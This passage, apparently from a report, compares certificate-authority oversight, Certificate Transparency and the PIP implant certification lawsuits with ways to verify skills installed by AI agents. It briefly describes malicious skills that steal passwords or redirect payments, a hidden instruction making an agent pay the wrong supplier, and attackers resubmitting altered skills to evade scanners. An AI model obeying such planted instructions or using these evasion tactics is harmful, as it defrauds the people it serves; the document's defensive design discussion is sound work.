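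It also leaves the vetting of new members to a stage before any request arrives. Eight organisations form 28 pairs that must trust each other (8 × 7 ÷ 2), while 1,000 form 499,500. A federation that large would almost certainly appoint a body to check applicants, and that body would then control who could join.

**On-chain registries.** ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, includes a registry where an agent's owner can ask a validator to check a piece of work, and the validator records a score from 0 to 100. Anyone can act as a validator, and no central body can remove one. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) suggests using ERC-8004 to record the signatures on entries in an agent directory, so that users would depend less on one central signing service.

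A public blockchain can preserve a record of who gave which score, but it can't show that the score was right. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about web data in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, where they explain that such systems can prove which site a weather report came from but not that it rained. A criminal could also create 50 validators and have each give a malicious agent a score of 100. The importer's agent would need a list of validators to believe, and whoever wrote the list would be doing a browser maker's job without a browser maker's published rules. Allen and colleagues also find that mainstream AI developers have yet to adopt decentralised governance.

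Many agent registries don't select safety verifiers. The MCP Registry, for example, lists servers that give agents access to tools. Singh and colleagues explain that it checks the publisher's GitHub account and, for names based on a web domain, control of that domain. A listing is therefore only a claim about who published the server. The registry hosts no code and leaves code security to package indexes such as PyPI, where the malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared.

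### When the gatekeeper also sells

Browser makers have a conflict of interest too. Google runs its own CA, Google Trust Services, and could gain customers when Chrome removes a competitor. The temptation is limited because Google Trust Services has to meet the same Baseline Requirements and its incidents are on the public record. Mozilla, which sells no certificates, also judges the same CAs separately. If Chrome removed a competent rival for commercial reasons, Mozilla might well keep it, and the disagreement would be obvious.

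Agent platforms have fewer of these limits. Microsoft sells both Copilot Studio and the Defender service that can check Copilot Studio's agents. It also sells a directory that manages agents' identities, as Singh and colleagues describe. NVIDIA sells the hardware that Sentry needs and makes SkillSpector, one of the scanners on ClawHub. Either company could favour its own verifier without excluding others, by giving it more data or earlier access to new features, or by making it the default.

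DigiCert's *AI Agent Trust Overview* describes a package that combines almost every role. DigiCert, one of the largest CAs, sells an "AI Agent Passport" that records an agent's identity, its permissions and the person responsible for it. It also runs a public registry of agents, sells the checkpoint that allows or blocks their actions, and can revoke a passport automatically. DigiCert can therefore cut off a misbehaving agent without waiting for anyone else, which is an advantage. On the web, Chrome can retire DigiCert's roots, as it did with three of them in July. But a customer who buys the whole package for its agents has no comparable outsider to decide when DigiCert has failed. DigiCert would also lose a paying customer each time it refused a passport.

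A gatekeeper with a conflict of interest can still make good decisions. A platform that sells agents has a reason to choose good verifiers, because it loses money if its agents become known for stealing from their owners. This incentive is strongest for failures that people notice. It is weaker when a verifier quietly clears bad software, because the platform can save money and may never take the blame.

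Platforms could copy the parts of the root programmes that make favouritism easier to see. They could publish the conditions for accepting a verifier, apply them to their own products and report every verifier's failures in one public place. A platform could also let a panel from outside the company hear appeals, which even Mozilla doesn't do. In an emergency, the platform would have to remove the verifier before the panel heard the appeal, or a hijacked scanner could stay in use in the meantime.

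The importer can reduce the conflict by buying its agent and its verifier from different companies. In Copilot Studio, it could connect CrowdStrike's service instead of Defender. Microsoft would still decide what information CrowdStrike received and how long CrowdStrike had to answer.

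## Certificate Transparency: making a verifier's decisions public

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public logs that record website certificates. Anyone can read the logs, and an operator cannot remove or change an entry without leaving evidence. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) described the design two years after the break-in at DigiNotar, a certificate authority (CA). At the time of the break-in, nobody outside DigiNotar had a list of the certificates it had signed. A log does not stop a CA from issuing a false certificate, but it gives the website's owner a chance to find out.

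### How a certificate gets into a log

1. The CA signs a draft of the certificate, with a marker in it that makes browsers reject the draft, and sends it to several logs. A faulty draft counts as a faulty certificate, because signing it commits the CA to issuing the real one.
2. Each log checks that the draft comes from a CA it recognises, which keeps out spam and shows whom to blame. It then returns a signed timestamp, a promise to publish the entry within a fixed period. agwa.name's *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* (2018) gives this period as 24 hours for every log that Chrome then trusted.
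3. The CA copies the timestamps into the final certificate and gives it to the website's owner.
4. The browser checks the timestamps when it connects. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs if the certificate lasts up to 180 days, and from three if it lasts longer. At least two separate organisations must run those logs.
5. The website's owner, or a monitoring service, reads the new entries and looks for certificates that the owner never requested. If one turns up, the owner can ask the CA to revoke it.

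The browser never contacts a log, so the check doesn't slow the connection or reveal to the log which site someone is visiting. But the browser receives only a promise that the log will publish the certificate. Laurie and colleagues also warn that a timestamp doesn't guarantee that a certificate is genuine, because the site's owner may not have checked the logs, or the CA may have refused to revoke the certificate.

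For years, Google Chrome's rules allowed a CA to leave a certificate out of the logs. Chrome rejected unlogged certificates, but software that didn't check for timestamps accepted them. Since 15 June 2026, Chrome has required every CA in its root store to log a draft of each certificate before issuing the final certificate. DigiCert's *Logging public TLS/SSL certificates in to public CT logs* says its customers lost the right to opt out on 1 June.

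### How the log proves that it has changed nothing

The intruder at DigiNotar could alter the company's records. CT logs make such changes detectable by arranging their entries in a Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes, which here are 32-byte fingerprints of the data.

In a log with eight certificates, the log first hashes each certificate. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash is left, called the root hash:

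```
                  root hash
               /             \
          H1234               H5678
         /     \             /     \
      H12       H34       H56       H78
     /   \     /   \     /   \     /   \
    H1   H2   H3   H4   H5   H6   H7   H8
```

H3 is the hash of certificate 3, and H34 is the hash of H3 and H4 joined together. The log signs the root hash along with the number of entries.

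An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log. For certificate 3, the log supplies the hashes H4, H12 and H5678. The person checking computes H3 from the certificate, combines it with H4 to get H34, combines that with H12 to get H1234, and combines that with H5678. If the result matches the signed root hash, certificate 3 is in the tree, because no computer could feasibly find false hashes that give the same result. The proof needs one hash for each level, and each extra level doubles the number of certificates. A log of a billion certificates needs only about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes, since 2^30 is about 1.07 billion.

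A consistency proof shows that the log has only added entries. Suppose a monitor saved the signed root hash, H1234, when the log had four certificates. The log now has eight, and it supplies H5678. The monitor combines H1234 with H5678 and compares the result with the new root hash. If the log had replaced certificate 2, the two would not match. Other sizes need slightly longer proofs. Going from six certificates to eight requires H1234, H56 and H78. The first two reproduce the old root hash, and all three produce the new one.

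Neither proof stops a log from keeping two trees. A dishonest log could show a victim a tree that contains a false google.com certificate and show Google a tree without it, and each tree would pass both tests. The two sides can detect the fraud only by comparing the signed root hashes they received. Two different signed root hashes for the same number of entries prove to anyone that the log was dishonest. Laurie and colleagues expected everyone who used the logs to "gossip" about root hashes in this way, but left the method to a later document.

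Chrome protects its users in part by requiring certificates to be logged by two different operators, so an attacker would need both to lie. *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) explains that when few organisations ran logs, Google required every certificate to appear in one of its own. Google dropped that rule in April 2022, a year after Chrome had begun auditing timestamps to check whether certificates had been added to logs as promised.

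### What the logs have caught, and how they fail

Chrome began to require CT for Extended Validation certificates in 2015 and for most public certificates in 2018, according to Encryption Consulting's *What Certificate Transparency Is and Why It Matters*. Mozilla did not announce a CT check for Firefox until February 2025, when it covered desktop version 135 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*). It added Android from version 145 (Mozilla, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4*). Firefox takes its list of trusted logs from Google, so Google's choice of logs applies in both browsers.

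In the logs' best-known success, Google used them to find test certificates that Symantec had not reported. agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) credits CT with the removal of several untrustworthy CAs and says that false certificates used to go mostly unnoticed. Andrew Ayer, who wrote it, runs a monitoring service, but the Symantec case supports the claim. Chrome also relies on the logs' timestamps for its dated cut-offs, and Firefox uses their contents to compile its list of revocations.

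Logs fail quite often. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counted 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of which ended the log's useful life. In six cases, a log issued a timestamp for a certificate it never published. In four, a log signed root hashes that contradicted each other, which is also what a dishonest log would do. Ayer traced only one failure to an attack, though four have no confirmed cause. Most came from ordinary faults, such as accepting certificates faster than the log could store them.

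One log, Yeti 2022, failed because a single bit was wrong. On 30 June 2021 Ayer's monitor downloaded the log's first 65,569,149 entries, computed the root hash and found that it did not match the signed hash. Ayer traced the error to one entry and, by flipping each bit of its hash in turn, found the one that a hardware fault or cosmic ray had probably changed. The operator could not repair the log, because it had already signed the wrong root hash. Websites kept working because their certificates also carried timestamps from other logs. The case is good evidence that the mathematics works, since an outsider found one wrong bit among 65 million entries.

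Software can also lose the protection of the check, sometimes while still running it. Chrome stops requiring timestamps if it has gone 70 days without a new list of logs, so it fails open after a delay. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* explains that other apps that had used Chrome's list now receive a frozen one containing "mimic" logs, which record nothing and whose private keys anyone can download. These apps still require timestamps, but anyone can make them, and Google warns developers that they get none of CT's guarantees.

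### Fina and the certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up websites' addresses for millions of devices. To open an encrypted connection to the service, a device checks a certificate for 1.1.1.1 rather than for a name, because it can't look up names yet. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian financial agency that also runs a small CA, issued 12 certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission.

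Someone who held the private key for one of these certificates and controlled a victim's connection could have posed as Cloudflare's service and sent the victim to fake websites, but only if the victim's software trusted Fina. Microsoft's root store included Fina by default, while those of Apple, Android, Chrome and Mozilla did not. Fina was also on the EU's list of approved companies.

Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists when the certificates were issued and revoked. Fina revoked five within 33 minutes, while the other seven stayed valid for between nine days and more than three months. On 6 November 2024 Fina revoked three in less than five minutes, so someone there had apparently reviewed them. Fina then issued six more.

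Every one of the 12 was in the public logs. Cloudflare operates CT logs and also runs a monitor that warns its customers about unexpected certificates, yet it noticed nothing for 18 months. The events of September 2025 then moved quickly:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September, 05:23 | Someone posts about the certificates on the forum Hacker News |
| 2 September, 04:50 | Cloudflare receives a report through its channel for security flaws and misjudges it |
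| 3 September, 02:35 | Cloudflare receives a second report and misjudges that too |
| 3 September, 10:59 | Cloudflare's staff see a report on a public mailing list |
| 3 September, 12:08 | Cloudflare declares an incident |
| 3 September, 12:23 | Cloudflare has a list of nine certificates |
| 3 September, 21:27 | Microsoft tells Cloudflare that it is blocking the certificates |
| 4 September, 06:33 | Fina revokes the last of them |

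Cloudflare had a list of most of the certificates less than an hour and a half after its staff saw the report on the mailing list. "We failed three times," the company wrote. Its system did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses. Its filters were not good enough, and it manages too many names for staff to keep up with reviewing new certificates by hand. It also had not switched on alerts for all its domains, because they were so noisy. Cloudflare had a similar problem that July, when one of its new logs lost data and its monitor detected the fault but sent no alert (Valenta, 2025, *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*).

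Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky. Browsers require timestamps, but most software that uses 1.1.1.1 does not, and Chrome's rules did not bind a CA outside its root store. Fina said it had entered the address by mistake during internal tests, "and as such they were published" in the logs. Cloudflare replied that the error was signing a certificate for somebody else's address, not publishing the tests. If Fina had kept its tests out of the logs, probably nobody outside the agency would know about them.

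The harm seems to have been small. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse, although it could not have seen an interception close to the victim. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, but nobody else can confirm that it did. About 60% of queries to 1.1.1.1 are unencrypted, so an attacker who controls the connection can alter those without a certificate.

Youfu Zhang (2025) posted the case on Mozilla's forum in *Incident Report*, and within two days other participants had found more faulty Fina certificates that the monitoring had not caught. One was for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle. Others named private network addresses, which no CA can verify, or website names with spaces in them.

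Perincic answered for the agency in *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*. Fina's written policy had allowed such test certificates since 2019. Its internal reviews sampled certificates but had left out the test ones "by oversight", and it had no software to catch badly formed certificates before issue. Perincic also disclosed that 33 valid certificates for payment services were not in the logs. Croatia's supervisor ordered an audit by a firm that had never audited Fina, and the firm delivered its report in February 2026.

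Unmitigated Risk (2025) argues that CT still proved its value, because many such certificates would never come to light without the logs, and the risk of leaving a record may deter some attackers. The first point is sound, though nobody can measure the deterrent effect. But logs only help catch these certificates if someone monitors them attentively. In this case, the log held everything Cloudflare needed from the first day, and Cloudflare had more expertise and a stronger reason to read it than almost any other website owner.

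### A log of safety verdicts

A similar log could record what scanners decide about skills and software packages. The design below is a sketch, not an existing system. Each entry would describe one verdict on one exact item:

| Field | Example | Failure it would help expose |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the item | The files of the importer's invoice skill | A verdict on a different version |
| Verifier and its signature | Scanner A | A forged verdict |
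| Scanner version | Version 5.1, with the rules of 1 March | A clearance that predates the current rules |
| Time, set by the log | 4 March, 09:12 | Backdating |
| Verdict and its scope | "Clean" for known malware, with network activity not examined | A narrow check that looks like a broad one |
| Expiry | 11 March | A stale approval |
| Later changes | A link to the earlier entry, with the new verdict and the reason | A quiet reversal |

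Suppose the importer's agent wants to install the skill on 9 March. It hashes the downloaded files and looks for a matching entry. If the developer changed a line of code on 6 March, the hash is different and the agent finds no verdict. By 12 March the clearance has expired, so the agent needs a new one. The hash check would also have caught the altered versions of trivy-action, provided users had a logged hash to compare with.

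Without a public log, as is the case today, a verifier's quiet reversals are harder to detect. A scanner might rate a skill malicious on Monday and clean on Wednesday, after its developer complains. The change may be correct, but someone who looks on Thursday sees only "clean". An append-only log would keep both verdicts, and anyone could count how often a verifier reversed a verdict and for whose products. The verifier could also detect an intruder by searching the log for verdicts that carry its signature but are missing from its own records.

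CT works because browsers reject certificates without timestamps. A verdict log would likewise need marketplaces or agent platforms to refuse unlogged clearances. Otherwise, a careless verifier would leave its worst ones out. The log should be manageable in size. If ClawHub's three scanners and its final judge all rechecked the 67,453 skills every day, they would add about 270,000 entries a day, or 98 million a year. An inclusion proof for a year's log would take 27 hashes.

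Contradictory verdicts would be easy to find, but there would be too many to act on. On ClawHub, an alert for every disagreement would cover 35,132 skills, more than half the marketplace. Many users would leave such noisy alerts switched off, as Cloudflare did for some of its domains. It would make more sense to alert users only when two scanners that look for the same threat disagree about the same file, or when one scanner contradicts itself without changing its rules. The importer could also limit alerts to the dozen skills it has installed, and automatically suspend a skill when a verdict changes to "malicious".

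The log would omit requests that the verifier never answered, because a time-out produces no verdict to record. The agent platform would have to log those cases itself.

### Published proposals for recording what agents do

Several projects would create signed records of agents' actions. They differ mainly in who signs, which determines who could falsify the record. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that an agent's own log is worthless if an attacker has taken over the agent, and that the operator could rewrite it too. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service receiving the agent's call signs the record instead.

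In the importer's case, the agent would present the payment company with an access token containing the importer's public key. The payment company carries out the order and writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the reply. It encrypts the receipt so that only the importer can read it, signs it and publishes it in a public log. Independent witnesses also sign the log's root hash, which makes it harder for the log's operator to show different people different versions of the log. The importer can later collect its receipts without the agent's help.

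Sello treats the log's timestamp as authoritative, so someone who steals a service's key cannot create receipts that appear to predate the theft.

Most of the comparison below relies on Figuera's descriptions of competing projects:

| Proposal | Who signs the record | Public log? |
|---|---|---|
| Sello | The service that the agent calls | Yes, with encrypted contents |
| Signet | The tool's server signs its response | No |
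| AgentROA | A gateway that the operator controls | Intended |
| Pipelock | A separate program that the operator runs | Not described |
| Agent Passport System | The agent, for records of its actions | Not described |
| draft-farley-acta | Whoever runs the proxy between agent and tool | No |
| *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* | The parties to each interaction | No, a linked private ledger |

Tom Farley's draft comes closest to a log of verdicts, because it records decisions to allow or refuse access. But the proxy's operator can leave out an embarrassing decision.

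*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* instead describes a system that puts a hash of all an agent's tools into the agent's certificate, so that adding or changing a tool invalidates the certificate until someone approves the change. In tests with chains of five to 20 agents, the system detected all seven staged attacks and raised no false alarms. For a closed-source tool, however, it hashes only the public description, such as the tool's name and version, so the tool's maker could change the code without changing the hash.

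Figuera acknowledges that Sello has gaps. An agent that does damage without calling a participating service leaves no receipt, services can collude with the operator, and services currently have no reason to issue receipts. None of these records shows whether an action was safe. If a hidden instruction made the agent pay the wrong supplier, the receipt would accurately record the payment and help the importer prove what happened, but only after the money had gone.

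### Nobody owns the true answer

CT relies on website owners knowing which certificates for their sites are false. Cloudflare did not need to investigate whether it had requested a certificate from Fina. Nobody can check a safety verdict this way. The scanner has only its own result, and the operator couldn't judge the skill without the scanner. A malicious skill's developer knows the truth but will not disclose it.

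This could bias the corrections, although this is an inference that nobody seems to have tested. Honest developers whose skills a scanner wrongly flags will find the entry and complain, but attackers will not report that their skills were wrongly cleared. A verifier that responds to complaints would therefore mostly hear that it was too strict, and might become more lenient each year without anyone intending it.

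A few entries do have an owner. Attackers have cloned existing skills and added malicious code, and the original author could watch the log for copies under other names. That author would recognise an unauthorised clone at once, but this again checks only identity, so it would not reveal a malicious skill that its author had written from scratch.

### Retesting, bounties and incident matching

Without an owner, a verdict log would need other ways to find false clearances. A platform could have a second scanner retest skills that the first had cleared. Retesting skills at random would reveal little, because by ClawHub's final verdicts only about nine in every 10,000 skills that VirusTotal did not flag were malicious. Even a perfect retest of 1,000 would find roughly one. Comparing two scanners would be harder still. If one let through twice as many malicious skills as the other, retesting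 10,000 clearances from each might find nine cases and 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The platform would do better to retest skills that can send money or read passwords, and to repeat the test whenever the scanner gets new rules.

The platform could also test the scanner by writing malicious skills, submitting them under ordinary names and keeping them out of users' reach. Because the platform would know that every one of these skills was malicious, a hundred of them would reveal more about the scanner's misses than thousands of random retests. However, planted skills may not resemble real attacks. VirusTotal did much worse on attacks that researchers had generated than on those they had collected.

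Bounties would pay outsiders to search for malicious skills that the verifier had cleared. To claim one, a hunter would have to run the skill in a sealed environment and show that it stole something. The reward would need to be generous, because if nine skills in 10,000 are malicious, a $500 bounty averages only 45 cents for each skill examined. At that rate, hunters would either automate the work or examine only suspicious skills. They might also publish a malicious skill themselves, get it cleared and claim the money. A platform could accept these submissions as planted tests and pay for them only if the hunter had registered them in advance. If the verifier paid the bounties, each false clearance would cost it money.

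In incident matching, an operator that discovers a theft searches the log for the hash of every skill its agents had installed. If 30 operators report thefts and 25 of them had the same skill, investigators have a strong lead, and they can see in the log who cleared the skill, when, and under which rules. This requires operators to have kept a list of the exact versions they installed, and victims to report thefts they might prefer to hide. A popular skill will also turn up among victims by chance, so investigators must compare how common it is among victims with how common it is among operators who lost nothing.

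All of these methods leave some false clearances undiscovered. A low count of known errors could mean that a verifier is good or that few people have tested it, so the log should also show how many of the verifier's clearances anyone has rechecked.

### What publishing would cost

A public log reveals information that verifiers now keep private. An entry for a skill that a company wrote for its own use could show competitors what it is working on. Replacing the skill with a hash hides its contents, but a hash protects short or predictable data poorly. Suppose the log contained the plain hash of a payment order to a known supplier, and only the amount was secret. An ordinary computer could hash the order with each of the ten million possible amounts up to €100,000, counted in cents, and find the one that matches in seconds. Adding a long random number to the order before hashing it would prevent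 this.

Sello puts its hashes inside the encrypted part of the receipt, which avoids that problem. The unencrypted part still identifies the service's key and contains a hash of the agent's token, so an observer could apparently count how often the same agent used the payment company, without learning what it paid. Looking up a skill would also reveal to the log's operator what an agent was about to install, much as revocation queries revealed to CAs which sites people visited. CT's solution works here too, since the marketplace could deliver the timestamps with the skill.

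Attackers can read the logs as well. Unmitigated Risk points out that they could search CT logs for CAs with a record of mistakes and target the weakest. A verdict log would show which scanner clears the most skills and which has not updated its rules for months. An attacker could also see when a scanner first recognised a malicious skill, then alter the skill and resubmit it. Attackers can already learn much of this by submitting skills and waiting for the results, so the log would mainly save them time.

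A platform could limit the help it gave attackers by publishing every verdict immediately but withholding the scanner's detailed reasons for two weeks. Users would still get the warning when they needed it, but the developer of a wrongly flagged skill would have to wait two weeks to find out what to dispute. The verifier could send developers the reasons privately, but attackers whose skills were flagged would then receive them too.

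## TÜV Rheinland and the breast implants: when a verifier must pay

A public log can show that a verifier was wrong, but victims who want compensation usually have to persuade a court that the verifier owes them money. Thousands of women have sued TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company that approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP had secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. It collapsed in 2010, when the fraud came to light, and TÜV Rheinland was one of the few defendants left with money. German courts have rejected the claims and French courts have ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay, although both were applying the same European directive.

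### What TÜV Rheinland inspected

In the European Union, a certifier hired by the manufacturer, rather than a state agency, approves a breast implant before it goes on sale. This certifier, called a "notified body", is one that a member state has judged competent and reported to the European Commission. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* divides the notified body's work under the Medical Devices Directive into three tasks: inspecting the manufacturer's quality system, examining the design file, and later checking that the manufacturer still follows the approved system. If the notified body finds no problems, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on its product and sell it throughout the EU.

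TÜV Rheinland first approved PIP's quality system in October 1997. Its auditors visited PIP 13 times up to January 2010 and never reported a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen count eight assessments between 1998 and 2008, all of which they say PIP knew about in advance. Before each visit, PIP switched production back to the approved silicone and hid every trace of the industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland never tested an implant, and the directive did not generally require it to.

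French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. By then PIP had sold nearly a million of the implants, and Le Quotidien du Médecin gives an estimate of 400,000 victims, mostly in Latin America. More than half of the 30,000 women affected in France had their implants removed, and 7,500 had suffered a problem such as a leak or inflammation.

### A duty to follow up warning signs

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the scandal. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had inspected PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the directive required certifiers to do.

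In *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case involving breast implants* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union summarises its ruling. A notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if it has evidence that a device may break the rules, it must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that certifiers are there to protect patients, but left each country's own law to decide when a patient can claim damages.

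Verbruggen and van Leeuwen point out a weakness in this rule. A certifier that only makes announced visits is very unlikely to discover a fraud like PIP's, so it is unclear where the evidence would come from. The rule could even reward a certifier for not checking the accounts, since it would then see fewer warning signs.

### Why German and French courts disagreed

The Bundesgerichtshof dismissed Schmitt's case in June 2017. She had not shown that TÜV Rheinland knew, or should have known, about the fraud before she received her implants.

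A later ruling was more favourable to victims. A health insurer had sued for €50,287.15, the cost of operations on 26 women. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020) held that patients had no claim under the contract between PIP and its certifier, but could have one in tort, the law of civil wrongs, if the certifier had carelessly broken its legal duties. The judges reasoned that a notified body does the job of a state agency. Victims might be able to sue the state if an agency carelessly approved a dangerous medicine, so it would be odd if they could never sue a private certifier. The judges also worried that if only the manufacturer could sue, a certifier would risk a claim for being too strict but none for being too lax.

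The judges sent the insurer's case back to a lower court to establish the facts. The principle doesn't seem to have helped anyone in Germany. TÜV Rheinland (2023) announced that a court in Darmstadt had dismissed the last German claim, after more than 240 other dismissals. In its statement, the company describes the German courts as unanimous and mentions the 2017 judgment, but leaves out the 2020 one, which overturned a dismissal.

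A French court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned that reversal in 2018 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). In a separate case, the Aix appeal court found against TÜV Rheinland in February 2021. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports an award of €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, or at least €39 million in total.

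PIP's purchasing records contained the evidence that decided the French litigation. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) relied on the findings of a criminal investigation. In 2004 PIP bought none of the approved gel, Nusil, yet it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked the purchasing department that November. PIP removed its purchases of unapproved gel from the computer system, but it did not falsify the Nusil records. The court called the mismatch between purchases and production an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit.

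Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, writing before this ruling, say that PIP falsified invoices so that it seemed to have bought the expected amount of medical gel. If that were true, the auditors could hardly have noticed a gap. The French court accepted the investigators' account, which probably explains much of the difference between the two countries. Courts in both countries asked whether the certifier had ignored a warning sign, but the French judges had much better evidence of one.

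TÜV Rheinland replied that the comparison was harder than it sounded. An auditor would have had to separate purchases of this gel from those of many other materials, work out how much gel each type of implant needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. Those difficulties would be a good reason for missing a small shortfall but a weak one for missing a full year without a single purchase, especially since, as the court noted, the auditors could simply have asked the supplier.

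The criminal courts recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of PIP's fraud, as the company stresses in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), and PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence. But French courts also found that TÜV Rheinland had been careless.

The May 2023 ruling made that finding of fault final but left open how many women the company must pay. One appeal court had held it responsible for implants certified from April 2001. The Cour de cassation found this contradictory, because the investigation had found that the fraud began in October 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the missing purchases in November 2004. A woman who received her implants in 2003 was a victim of the fraud, but the auditors could not have protected her by noticing a warning sign in late 2004. The Paris appeal court had held the company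 responsible only from September 2006, which excluded several hundred women. The Cour de cassation overturned that limit too and sent all the disputes to a court in Lyon.

Payments can be larger once doctors have assessed a woman's injuries. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that 13 women were awarded between €7,000 and just over €37,000 each, with an average of €16,555. In *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) cite two further rulings from 2024 in which the Cour de cassation again held that the certifier could be liable for failing to make surprise or evidence-based inspections.

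### The questions a court would ask about a scanner

A court first asks whether the verifier owed the victim a duty. The German judges found such a duty because a statute gave notified bodies the job of protecting patients. No comparable statute covers companies that scan skills for AI agents, so a victim would have to rely on a contract or general negligence law.

The court would then look at what the verifier had agreed to check. TÜV Rheinland had agreed to assess PIP's procedures and design, so the women could not complain merely because it had never cut open an implant. A scanner that promises only to look for known malware would have a similar defence if it missed a new kind of attack. This gives verifiers a reason to define their checks narrowly in the contract, even if users see only the label "clean".

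A verifier with a narrow duty can be required to do more when there are warning signs. For a scanner, these might include a user's complaint or another scanner's verdict that the same file steals passwords. A public log of verdicts would make such signs easier to find. It would also make it harder for a verifier to claim later that it had not known about them, so some verifiers may resist such a log.

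Reliance should be easier to prove for agents than it was for patients. The Bundesgerichtshof noted that the women had not based their choice of implants on TÜV Rheinland's work, which was invisible to them. This counted against them in contract law but did not rule out a claim in tort. An agent may leave a record that it requested a verdict, received "clean" and installed the skill two seconds later.

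Finally, the victim must show that a proper check would have prevented the harm. The French judges accepted this because PIP's staff hid the industrial gel only when they knew that auditors were coming, so a surprise visit would have exposed it. With a scanner, the victim would need to show that a competent scan on that day would have caught the skill. A verifier that failed to return a verdict could also blame the operator for keeping a default setting that allows actions without one.

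### Later rules on surprise inspections

The EU replaced the directive with a stricter regulation in 2017. A notified body must now visit the manufacturers of higher-risk devices without warning at least once every five years, and test samples of their products. Prescrire, a French medical journal, warned that the notified bodies' stronger powers would take years to have an effect.

PIP used the industrial gel for about seven and a half years, so a surprise visit would very probably have fallen within that time. One visit every five years still leaves a manufacturer a long time to cheat, and the manufacturer still chooses and pays the certifier. But PIP's method depended on knowing when to hide the gel, and a manufacturer can't know that if the visit is unannounced.

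### What verifiers promise in their contracts

Most verifiers for websites and agents use contracts to limit their liability. Free software often comes with no guarantee. The MIT licence, which OpenClaw and many other agent tools use, provides software "as is" and "without warranty of any kind". The subscriber agreement for Let's Encrypt's free certificates likewise excludes liability for losses.

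Paid services usually limit their liability. Microsoft's standard customer agreement caps its liability for a subscription at what the customer paid for the product in the 12 months before the incident. For free products, the cap is $5,000. The CA/Browser Forum's rules for Extended Validation certificates, the most thoroughly checked kind, set a minimum for such caps. A certificate authority (CA) may not limit its liability to less than $2,000 per certificate for each customer or relying party with a proven claim. A cap at that minimum could cover a shopper who lost the price of a television, but a company that lost €200,000 might recover only about 1%.

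Delta Air Lines' dispute with CrowdStrike, whose service can check Copilot Studio's tool calls, shows how much a liability cap can matter. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers. Delta put its losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said its contract limited any liability to the "single-digit millions". In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence, which contractual caps often do not cover. A customer harmed by a wrong verdict, rather than a bad update, would probably face the same argument about the cap.

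A liability cap normally binds only those who agreed to it. Outsiders such as PIP's patients are not bound by the cap, but they also have no contract to sue under.

European law already treats some verifiers more strictly. Under the eIDAS regulation, a CA must compensate any person or company it harms by intentionally or negligently breaching the regulation. The law presumes that a CA with qualified status was at fault unless the CA proves otherwise. A CA can limit its liability by stating in advance what its certificates may be used for, if outsiders can see those limits. The right to compensation is also worth little if the CA has no money, as with DigiNotar, which went bankrupt within weeks. But a similar law for safety verdicts would spare victims much of the argument over duty and proof that went on in the PIP courts for a decade.

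### A skill marked clean and a loss of €200,000

Suppose a retailer gives an importer €200,000 to pay an overseas supplier. The importer's AI agent installs an invoice skill that a marketplace has labelled "clean", based on an outside scanner's verdict. The skill replaces the supplier's account number with a thief's, and the money is lost. The retailer, the importer, the marketplace and the scanning company are all in the EU.

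**The skill's author.** If the author is the thief, they owe the whole sum, but the importer probably can't identify them. Arbel and colleagues compare tying an AI's actions to a person with the identity checks banks must run on their customers. Few marketplaces check skill authors that carefully. If attackers hijacked an honest developer's account, a free licence will normally rule out a contract claim against the developer. The importer could argue negligence, for instance if the developer had published a password by mistake, but a volunteer is unlikely to have €200,000.

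The importer has a contract with the verifier, the scanner's maker, only if it bought the service itself. If the marketplace arranged the scan, the importer needs another legal basis for a claim against the maker, and whether one exists may depend on the country.

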